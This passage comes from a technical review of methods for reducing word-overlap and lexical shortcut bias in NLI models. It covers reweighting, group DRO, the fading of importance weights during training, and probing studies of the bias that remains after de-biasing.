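| Product plus ordinary loss, fixed mixture | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Mixture guided by similarity | 82.8% | 68.1% |

Compared with the plain product, the guided mixture recovered 1.7 points on MNLI and kept the gain on HANS. This supports the claim that some of the down-weighted examples were useful. The guided mixture's advantage over a fixed mixture is less clear, since it scored 1.5 points higher on HANS but 0.5 lower on MNLI. On symmetric FEVER, the guided mixture scored 67.0% and a fixed one 65.2%, with standard deviations of about two points.

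Modarressi and colleagues ran every method they compared themselves, because the published code often gave different results from the papers. For example, the product of experts by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues scored 66.3% on HANS in the original paper but 63.6% when Modarressi and colleagues ran it. Many of the gains of one method over another are no larger than this 2.7-point gap.

### Mislabelled examples

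A weak model also appears to get an example wrong when the label is wrong. Suppose annotators had mislabelled a random 5% of the toy dataset. Of the 900 easy pairs, 45 would now look like counterexamples, alongside 95 real ones. Balancing the labels gives these 140 pairs half of the total weight, so wrong labels would account for about 16% of it instead of 5%. A stronger artefact makes the problem worse. If the overlap rule were right on 99% of the pairs before the errors, about five out of six apparent counterexamples would be mislabelled.

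Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge this as a limitation of minimax training, and one of their examples illustrates it. The premise "Some people do I know" and the hypothesis "I do know some people" have the label "neutral", although the first seems to entail the second. The pair has a weight of 3.65, among the highest they print.

Korakakis and colleagues tested the effect by adding 5% wrong labels to MNLI. Ordinary BERT then scored 41.8% on MNLI, JTT 36.9%, minimax training 35.1% and InterpoLL 64.8%. The weighting methods did worse than ordinary training, which fits the argument. But ordinary BERT had scored 84.9% on clean data, and it should not have lost half of its accuracy when 95% of the labels were still correct. It also scored 38.1% on HANS, where giving the same answer every time scores 50%. Something other than the wrong labels probably contributed, so the experiment is weak evidence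 of how much label noise harms each method.

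## Why weights can lose their effect during training

Weights influence which training examples a model gets wrong when it cannot get them all right. A large neural network can eventually get every training example right, which leaves no mistakes to redistribute. Experiments and proofs suggest that weights make little difference to such a network, although weighting clearly changed BERT's HANS scores in short training runs.

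### Weights that fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They trained 17 versions for 1,000 passes over the data each, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled "dog". By the end of training, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

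On average, 82% of the 17 versions agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with identical weights but different random starting values agreed 78% of the time, so the weights seem to have affected the labels no more than the random starting values did. The comparison is slightly biased towards that conclusion, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which average out some of the randomness.

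The effect of the weights faded in text too, but slowly. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT on the Microsoft paraphrase data (MSRP) and counted how many test pairs it labelled as paraphrases. With the most uneven weights, this number took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

Some common training techniques preserved part of the weights' effect. With an L2 penalty, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared size of the parameters, the weights still affected the model after 1,000 passes. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step, did not preserve the effect. The weights also still affected a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers, after 1,000 passes, but without batch normalisation the network behaved like the ordinary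 one. Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain the batch normalisation result. They were also uneasy about relying on the L2 penalty, because the weights' effect then depends on a setting unrelated to how biased the data are.

In all these experiments, each class had a single weight, whereas correcting for word overlap requires different weights for examples in the same class. But the usual explanation for why weights lose their effect does not depend on the choice of weights.

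### Why the boundary stops depending on the weights

Training data are linearly separable if a straight boundary can put every example on the correct side. An example's margin, *z*, is the classifier's score for it, counted as positive if the classifier is right. For a large margin, the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two labels) is close to e^(−z). Once every margin is positive, doubling all the parameters doubles the margins and lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps enlarging the parameters.

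A weight *w* changes the loss on an example to

w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)),

which is the same as subtracting a fixed amount from its margin. For a weight of 9, that amount is ln 9, or about 2.2. This matters when margins are around 1 or 2, but the margins keep growing and the 2.2 does not.

Meanwhile, the examples closest to the boundary increasingly dominate the loss. If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the first has about 7 times the loss of the second. After the parameters double, the margins are 20 and 24, and the ratio of the losses is about 55. Training therefore shifts the boundary away from the closest examples until moving it further from one would bring it closer to another. The result is the maximum-margin boundary, which has the largest possible distance to its nearest training example. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers, and their proof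 prompted Byrd and Lipton's experiments. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so any set of positive weights leads to the same one.

An example with two training pairs shows how slowly this happens. Suppose pair A, an entailment, lies at the point (1, 0), and pair B, a non-entailment, lies at (0, −1). The classifier's score is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, so its boundary is a straight line through the origin. Pair B is a counterexample with a weight of 9. If both parameters start at zero, the loss is exactly e^(−z) and the steps are very small, then after training time *t* (the number of steps times the learning rate) the parameters are

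θ₁ = ln(1 + t) and θ₂ = ln(1 + 9t).

| Training time | θ₁ | θ₂ | Distance from A to boundary | Distance from B to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 6.80 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 11.41 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 16.01 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At first the boundary lies much further from B than from A. The gap between the two parameters soon settles at 2.2 while both keep growing, so the boundary turns towards the position halfway between the two pairs, where it would have been from the start without weights.

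This also explains why L2 and dropout have different effects. An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing, so the fixed 2.2 never becomes negligible, whereas dropout does not penalise large parameters.

### Memorised counterexamples

The fading of the weights matters when the maximum-margin boundary reflects a shortcut instead of the meaning of the sentences. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that the boundary often reflects the shortcut in large networks. In one task, networks had to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, among whom blonde men are rare. The researchers weighted the data so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally, and trained networks of increasing width. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group. The widest networks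 classified every training image correctly but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group on new images, even though their average error was lower than the narrowest network's. The widest networks had memorised the rare training images without learning anything that carried over to similar ones.

The proposed explanation is that training tends towards the solution that requires the least memorising. In the toy dataset of 1,000 pairs, a network that relies on word overlap has to memorise the 100 counterexamples. If its best reading of the sentences' meaning is still wrong for 20% of pairs, relying on meaning would require it to memorise 200. The shortcut therefore requires less memorising, and giving the counterexamples nine times the weight changes neither number. If easy pairs are deleted until only 50 pairs remain in each of the four cells, overlap is still wrong on 100 of the remaining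 200 pairs but meaning is wrong on only 40, so relying on meaning requires less memorising.

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many random "noise" features that it can use to memorise examples. There, each memorised example increases the size of the parameters, and the maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest parameters that fit the data. The theorem assumes at least 2,000 examples that fit the shortcut for every one that does not, far more than in most language datasets. But simulations gave a similar result when 90% of the examples fitted the shortcut, the same share as in the toy dataset. The best small model got 28.5% of the worst group wrong, and large models about 55%. The shortcut feature in these simulations was much less noisy than the feature the model should have used. When the team balanced the groups, or made the shortcut feature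 noisier than the intended feature, larger models no longer did worse.

Deleting data worked better than weighting it on the photographs. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of them misclassified 15.1% of the worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all of them with weights. These experiments used only images and synthetic data, so they do not show how a pre-trained language model would behave.

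### What the weights still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out what influence remains. For a linear classifier on separable data, they proved that after *t* steps the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

( ln n + D(p*‖w) + M ) / ( γ* · ln t ).

Here *n* is the number of examples, γ* is the maximum margin, and *M* limits how large or small a weight can be. The term D(p*‖w) measures how far the weights are from p*, which is concentrated on the examples nearest the final boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so the bound shrinks to zero for any choice of weights, but good weights make it smaller at any given step. Extra weight on hard examples may therefore help a model reach the same solution sooner. This could explain some of the gains in short training runs, including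 those from methods that use a weak model's mistakes to find hard examples.

If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights have a lasting effect on the part that cannot be separated. This is the classical case, in which a model has too few parameters to fit all the data.

Weights can lose their effect even if they change at every training step. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, considered any method that minimises a weighted loss, whether the weights are fixed or changing. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each step changes the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs, and the weights affect only the coefficients. If the inputs are linearly independent,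 only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the examples. The final model therefore depends on the examples and the starting point, not on the weights.

Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training and training with fixed or adaptive weights all converged to the same parameters. They extended the proof to very wide networks with squared loss, and showed that adding a mild L2 penalty does not make the weights matter. If the penalised model's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of an ordinary model by at most about √ε. The weights can matter only if the penalty makes the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

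The minimax weights that Korakakis and Vlachos used on BERT belong to this class, because they add 1 to every weight, which keeps all the weights positive. The effect of a product of experts should fade for a similar reason. Multiplying the two models' probabilities adds ln b(k) to the main model's score for each label k, where b(k) is the bias-only model's probability for that label. Zhai and colleagues note that adding a constant to a score affects the course of training but not the boundary it finally approaches. In the toy dataset, the logarithms of the bias-only model's two probabilities, 90% and 10%, differ by ln 9, which is the same shift that a weight of 9 produces.

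### Remedies tested on MNLI

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses MNLI to test worst-group accuracy. It divides the sentence pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailments with one of these words, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. The shortcut is negation, so the scores do not measure reliance on word overlap.

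The table combines their BERT results with figures from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022).

| Training method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 passes | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary, 3 passes | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups, stopped early | 64.8% | 81.2% |
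| Subsampling to equal groups | 68.9% | – |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 78.6% |
| Last layer retrained | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Importance tempering | 75.9% | – |
| Group DRO, 20 passes | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 passes | 77.7% | 81.4% |

**Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO)** minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss. Training gives each group a weight *q*, repeatedly multiplies it by e^(η · loss), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant η controls how quickly the weights change. After 20 passes, BERT got at least 99% of every group's training pairs right with or without group DRO, and the worst-group test scores were nearly the same. After three passes, the worst-group test score was almost 12 points higher with group DRO. Early stopping did not improve ordinary training, so the gain came from combining it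 with group DRO. A stronger L2 penalty, which had worked as well as early stopping on images, did not help BERT.

Sampling the six groups equally failed even with early stopping. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this gave the rarest group too much emphasis and the others too little. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If one sixth of the draws come from the rarest group's 1,521 pairs, each pair comes up about 23 times per pass, or 68 times in three passes. BERT may well have memorised them. Group DRO can avoid this because a group's weight falls once its loss is low.

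Subsampling keeps 1,521 pairs from each group, a total of 9,126, or 4.4% of the training set. It gained only about three points over ordinary training. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) also found that balancing the groups did not match more complicated methods on MNLI, although it did on most datasets. The paper attributes the shortfall partly to the amount of data discarded.

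**Importance tempering** multiplies an example's margin *z* by a factor *f* inside the loss, instead of multiplying the loss itself, so the example contributes e^(−f·z). With *f* = ½, an example needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, however large the parameters become. In the example with pairs A and B, setting *f* to ½ for B makes the final boundary twice as far from B as from A (0.89 and 0.45). With BERT-large, Lu and colleagues report a worst-group score of 78.9%, compared with 76.9% for group DRO, 74.3% for weights and 74.0% for ordinary training. But *f* must be tuned by hand, and its best value depends on both the sizes of the groups and how hard the real task is compared with the shortcut.

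*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes replacing the logistic loss with one that shrinks like 1/z^α for large margins z, instead of exponentially, so that weights have a lasting effect. With α = 1 and a weight of 9 on B, B would end up about 2.1 times as far from the boundary as A.

These gains may depend heavily on the setup. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compares many methods, reports worst-group scores on MNLI of 69.5% for ordinary training, 69.3% for group DRO and 68.4% for Just Train Twice. Differences in tuning or in the available group labels could explain why these results conflict with the 12-point gain from group DRO, but the conflict makes that gain less certain.

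### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues start from the idea that a network may have learned the right features, but that these have too little influence on its answer. They train a network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer, which turns the features into scores for each label. They train a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples with groups of equal size. Reusing the training examples for this step works much less well, presumably because the network has already fitted them.

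Evidence for the idea comes from a test on photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them on a matching background. An ordinary network scored 73.8% on the worst group, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, so it had already learned to recognise the birds. In another test, each image had a simple digit in the top half and a picture of a car or truck in the bottom half. The label depended on the vehicle, but in the training data the digit always matched the label too. A new last layer could not identify the vehicle reliably, because the network had not learned enough about it.

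Word overlap in NLI may be closer to the second case. A model can tell "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors" only if its features record who did what to whom in both sentences and whether the two match. If fine-tuning on MNLI never produced such a feature, a new last layer can't make the distinction. Min and colleagues' results suggest that whether the model learns the feature depends on the construction, since a few hundred added pairs taught BERT about subject-object swaps but hardly helped with passives. In the UNMASK experiments, a new last layer did no better than ordinary training on NLI. The negation groups are probably an easier target, because a single word in the hypothesis identifies them.

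In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer re-training on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to the same spurious correlations.

### How far the theory applies to fine-tuning

The proofs assume that training continues until the model fits all its data, and mostly cover linear models or extremely wide networks. Fine-tuning usually stops well before then. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, BERT got 91.5% of its MNLI training pairs right after three passes of ordinary training and 99.9% after 20. Because the model still makes errors after three passes, weights can still affect what it learns, which is consistent with the gains on HANS.

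The best time to stop training is harder to determine, because ordinary BERT kept improving on HANS until about the tenth pass through the training data in Tu and colleagues' experiments. Longer training gives a model more time to learn from the counterexamples, but also more time to memorise them. Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment does not show which effect matters more, because it measured how often BERT answered "paraphrase" rather than how well it did on a challenge set.

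The argument about model size is weaker for pre-trained models. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger image networks did worse on rare groups, but BERT-large and RoBERTa-large do better on HANS than their smaller versions. This is compatible with Zhai and colleagues' result that the final model depends on the starting point, since pre-training provides a much better one.

Weights can also deteriorate when they are calculated from the model being trained. Some methods for fine-tuning large language models weight each token of a training answer by the probability that this model gives it. *PriFT* (2026) reports that these probabilities quickly drift from those of the original pre-trained model. In experiments on medical questions, weights from a frozen copy of the pre-trained model worked better, and weights from partly fine-tuned copies became less useful the longer the copies had trained.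 The experiments did not involve removing a shortcut, but the same drift could affect any method that calculates its weights from the model it is training.

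## What bias remains after de-biasing

De-biased models score better on challenge sets such as HANS, but each set tests only one kind of error. A model can improve on a set and still rely on the same shortcut in other sentences, or start relying on a different one. Researchers have looked for this remaining bias in the models' answers and in their internal representations.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

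Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance nearly every common word in a dataset at once. One of the most lopsided words is "nobody", which occurs in 2,381 SNLI training pairs, 2,368 of them contradictions. They used SNLI, MNLI, the Quora data and QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Their procedure gives every training pair a weight and aims for the same condition for each word *j* and label *y*:

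(total weight of pairs with word *j* and label *y*) / (total weight of pairs with word *j*) = 1/K,

where K is the number of labels. Thousands of such conditions are unlikely to hold exactly, so the procedure minimises the sum of the squared deviations. It covers all words that occur at least 100 times. The table gives the average distance between a label's share and 1/K.

| Dataset | Words | Equal weights | New weights |
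|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| Quora | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 |

The imbalance fell by about 70% on QNLI and the Quora data but only by 30% on SNLI, and it rose on MNLI. Equal weights would have left MNLI less imbalanced than the weights the procedure found, so the rise is a failure of the optimisation and doesn't prove that MNLI can't be balanced further. Serrano and colleagues point out that MNLI had little imbalance to begin with, and left it out of the training experiments.

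To detect a model's bias using test data with the same imbalance, they then took the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, leaving out very common function words. They sorted the test pairs containing these words into two groups. A pair with "nobody" belongs to the "usual" group if its label is "contradiction" and to the "unusual" group otherwise. A pair with several of the words can belong to both groups.

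If a model ignores these words, its correct answers should be spread evenly over the two groups. A permutation test checks this by considering every way of distributing the same number of correct answers among the pairs. The p-value is the proportion of these arrangements in which the usual group gets at least as many correct answers as it actually did.

Serrano and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each dataset with equal weights and three times with the new ones.

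| Dataset | p-values, equal weights | p-values, new weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Quora | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁶ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.0057 to 0.053 | 0.26 to 0.76 |

Every model trained on the re-weighted SNLI or Quora data was still biased (p ≤ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵). On QNLI the evidence of bias disappeared, although it had been weak before re-weighting.

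To rule out pre-training as the source of the remaining bias, the team trained recurrent networks from scratch on the same data. All of them were biased, including the one trained on re-weighted QNLI (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰). On the Quora data, the p-value was smaller with re-weighting than without it.

### How much bias a small p-value implies

A p-value depends on the number of test pairs as well as on the gap in accuracy, so it doesn't measure effect size. Suppose a model is right on 92% of the usual group and 90% of the unusual group. With 1,000 pairs in each group, the p-value is about 0.06. With 10,000 in each, it is about 4 in 10 million, although the gap is still two points. A p-value of 1.2 in 100,000 could therefore reflect a gap too small to matter in practice.

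The p-values can still be compared, because the models answered the same test pairs and had similar overall accuracy. When the p-values are converted into standard errors, the gap on SNLI falls from 10–12 to about 7.5. By this rough calculation, balancing the words eliminated between a quarter and two fifths of the gap.

A model that ignored the words completely might also fail the test. If annotators mislabelled a few contradictions containing "nobody", these would make up much of the tiny unusual group, and a perfect model would appear to get them wrong. Serrano and colleagues raise a similar concern about the training data, with the word "favorite" as their example. SNLI's photo captions rarely reveal what anyone's favourite thing is, so hypotheses with the word should nearly always be neutral. Those with another label may be poor examples, in which case giving them more weight would not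 help a model.

### Balanced words, unbalanced phrases

The weights also had the side effect of moving phrases' labels further, on average, from each dataset's overall proportions. Serrano and colleagues measured this on 200 two-word phrases picked at random from each dataset. The average distance rose from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI, from 0.134 to 0.173 in QNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 in the Quora data.

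Four invented hypotheses illustrate how this can happen:

| Hypothesis | Label | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outdoors smile | entailment | 1 | 1 |
| People outdoors sleep | contradiction | 1 | 2 |
| Two people talk | entailment | 1 | 1 |
| Someone stands outdoors | entailment | 1 | 1 |

"People" and "outdoors" each occur in two entailments and one contradiction. Doubling the weight of the contradiction balances both words, but it also skews the phrase "people outdoors", which was evenly split and now has two thirds of its weight on "contradiction". Any other positive weights that balance both words would also skew the phrase. To balance "people", the contradiction must weigh as much as the two entailments containing that word combined, so it must weigh more than the one containing the phrase.

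A model that reads phrases could use this new cue to recover the bias that the weights removed from single words. Serrano and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they measured the phrases in the data and did not test whether the models relied on them.

Some of the rise may also be noise. Most phrases in a random sample are rare, and uneven weights make a rare phrase's label shares fluctuate more. If a phrase occurs ten times and each occurrence has one of two labels at random, the share of either label differs from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. If uneven weights reduce the ten occurrences to an effective four, the average difference is 19 points.

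### Errors at low overlap

HANS contains only pairs with complete word overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested the whole range of overlap in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, then sorted all of SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy for each label.

| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
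|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to below 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to below 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to below 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to below 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0 to below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

Models mistake non-entailment for entailment almost only when the word overlap is complete. BERT gets just 13.3% of non-entailments right in that case, but 83.0% when the overlap is slightly lower. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports a similar contrast for RoBERTa-large, which scored 56.2% on the non-entailments in HANS and 93.6% on MNLI's own non-entailments with more than 80% overlap. The paper attributes part of the difference to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI. Unfamiliar grammar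 can't be the whole explanation, though, because SNLI's sentences are ordinary English. In one SNLI pair, the premise has a young lady giving an old man a hug, and the hypothesis has a young man giving the hug. Some of these rare SNLI pairs probably have wrong labels, which would make the models look worse than they are.

At lower overlap, the models make the opposite error and treat the low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. BERT gets only 64.5% of entailments right when the overlap is between 20% and 40%, and 55.5% when it is above zero but below 20%. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias. It affects a much wider range of pairs than the error HANS measures.

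The team then tried three remedies:

- Fine-tuning for 20 passes instead of three.
- A product of experts with TinyBERT as the weak model.
- Extra training on about 66,000 "forgettable" pairs, which a simple model that ignores word order had never learned, or had learned once and then got wrong.

All three methods raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS, from 29.3% to 32.6% with longer training, 55.9% with the forgettable pairs and 62.2% with the product. Accuracy on low-overlap entailments stayed about the same or fell with each method. The product also lowered accuracy on the entailments in HANS from 98.5% to 71.6%.

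The low scores may partly reflect difficulty rather than a shortcut. Inferring "People are outside" from "A couple sits in the grass" requires the knowledge that a couple is two people and that grass is usually outdoors. Low-overlap non-entailments are usually easier because the two sentences describe different things, such as a woman gardening and a lady cooking dinner. Unlike in HANS, the two labels therefore differ in difficulty as well as in whether the shortcut works.

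*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* separates the two causes better by training RoBERTa-large only on MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap, with equal numbers of each label so that overlap could not predict the label. The model still did badly on entailments with less than 20% overlap, so balancing the labels did not make up for the missing low-overlap examples. High-overlap entailments mostly require knowledge of word meanings, such as that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while low-overlap ones often require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold.

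The same experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks added to the hypothesis, gave a different result. A model trained only on pairs with the marks did about as well on pairs without them, and vice versa.

### Overlap in the internal representations

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined the models using probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a property of a sentence pair from only the list of numbers the main model uses to represent it. One probe predicted whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They trained it on equal numbers of pairs with and without this property, and kept it linear to limit how much computation it could do itself.

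Their main measure is compression. Sending someone a list of yes-or-no answers takes one bit per answer if the recipient knows nothing. It takes fewer if the recipient can use the model's representations to predict the answers. A compression of 4 means an average of a quarter of a bit per answer, including the bits needed to learn to predict them. The results below are for MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column gives accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

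| BERT model | Compression | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product with overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Focal loss with overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Product with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Focal loss with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI made word overlap easier to extract from its representations, and every de-biasing method tested on MNLI made it easier still. Strengthening the focal loss by raising its exponent γ from 1 to 4 further increased compression, which measures how easily a probe can extract this information.

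They repeated the analysis for other cues and datasets. In six of seven combinations, models that did better on the challenge set also had higher compression, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76. The exception was negation words in MNLI, with a correlation of −0.26. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models. On SNLI, two methods that use a weak model trained on a small sample also went against this pattern, raising the HANS score while slightly lowering the compression for overlap.

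A successful linear probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the information from the representation, but not that the main model's last layer uses it, or uses it wrongly. If the probe fails, the representation may still contain the information in a form that only a more complicated classifier can find.

A better model would also contain information about word overlap, since it has to detect that words match before it can compare their roles. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* argues that features like overlap combine with others into larger features that determine the label, and that a probe can recover the original feature from the larger one. For example, anyone who knows that a review contains "not good" also knows that it contains "not".

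If this is right, de-biasing should leave overlap readable but make an irrelevant feature harder to read. The paper tested this with RoBERTa-large:

| Training method | Compression, word overlap | Compression, exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subsample | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The result for the balanced subsample fits the prediction well. The other two methods barely changed how easily the probe could detect the exclamation marks, so they may have left more of the irrelevant cue in place.

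Deleting overlap from the representation is not a good solution. When the same researchers removed it step by step, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments dropped sharply at about the point where the probe could no longer detect overlap well. Removing the exclamation marks reduced accuracy only slightly. Ravuru and Srivastava tried a similar method, LEACE, which erases the directions in a model's representation that correspond to given features. When they applied it to the patterns found with UNMASK, BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell only from 84.3% to 82.3%.

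### When one cue replaces another

Training a model to avoid one shortcut can push it towards another. This is difficult to measure in real datasets because nobody knows all the cues, so Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six small datasets with two cues each. The bias-only model had access to the first cue, a particular word or number that tended to go with one label, but not to the second, an overlap between the two texts. In one dataset, the premise and hypothesis tended to begin with the same phrase if the pair was an entailment and with different phrases if it was not.

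Three of the tasks use sequences of ten numbers, and the other three use English sentences. The hidden-cue percentages are how often BERT's answer agreed with the cue, so 50% means the cue had no influence. The last two columns give accuracy on test pairs without either cue.

| Task | Hidden cue, ordinary | Hidden cue, re-weighted | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
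| Which first number is larger? | 53% | 59% | 95% | 94% |
| Which sum of five numbers is larger? | 61% | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| Is a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13? | 69% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Synonym or antonym? | 75% | 100% | 68% | 67% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Whom does the pronoun refer to? | 73% | 100% | 50% | 51% |

Re-weighting reduced agreement with the named cue as intended, from between 85% and 99% to about 50% on every task. But reliance on the hidden cue rose on every task, and accuracy without the cues barely changed. Testing only the named cue would have made the method look successful.

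The product of experts had much the same effect, though on some tasks it increased reliance on the hidden cue less. Confidence regularisation usually increased that reliance less than the other two methods did, and slightly reduced it on three tasks, but on most tasks it also reduced reliance on the named cue less. A larger model, DeBERTa, behaved similarly on the three language tasks.

A model can evidently use a shortcut even on a task it is able to do without one. The most surprising example is the logic task, which BERT could solve almost perfectly when there were no cues. Yet after re-weighting, its answers followed the hidden cue 90% of the time when the cue was present.

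On the synonym task, Ravichander and colleagues also found that re-weighting and the product of experts neutralised the named cue better with more training data. Models trained with either method relied more on the hidden cue when more of the labels were wrong. Filtering out all examples that contain the named cue worked worst when most of the data contained it, because few examples were left to train on.

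New examples can also strengthen existing correlations. To make counterfactually augmented data, people edit examples as little as possible to change their labels. For example, replacing "eating" with "drinking" in the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" turns it into a contradiction. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that such edits made some of SNLI's artefacts worse. They increased the share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation and the share of entailments among pairs with more than 90% word overlap.

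RoBERTa trained on the edited data scored 55.7% on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% when trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. Both versions scored below 10% on the non-entailments in HANS, which is too low to tell whether the stronger overlap correlation in the edited data had any effect.

Joshi and He attribute the problem to a lack of variety in the edits. If editors change only the verb, a model learns to compare verbs and may overlook a change from "two children" to "three children". Accuracy on test pairs with edited negations was 55.0% when half of the training examples were edits that only inserted words, compared with 69.3% after training on ordinary data. They also proved, for a simplified linear model, that editing only some of the relevant features can be worse than editing none, because the unedited features look as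 uninformative as the artefact. Under their assumptions, this happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding counterfactual examples was no better than adding a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes reduced performance on challenge examples. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports a similar side effect when correcting for social prejudice, where reducing one category of prejudice in a language model can increase another.

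### Why bias persists

One explanation is that nobody can fully balance language data, as Schwartz and Stanovsky argue. The unbalanced phrases in SNLI fit this view. But imbalance is not the only obstacle. Ravichander and colleagues also built versions of their datasets in which the named cue was the only cue. Re-weighting neutralised that cue, yet BERT stayed at chance on the divisibility and pronoun tasks. Accuracy improved clearly only on the task of comparing the first numbers, from 87% to 96%.

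The counterexamples may also be too few or too similar. Serrano and colleagues note that groups of examples with equal total weight are not necessarily equally varied. The weights may also lose their effect during training, since the team fine-tuned for 15 passes over the data.

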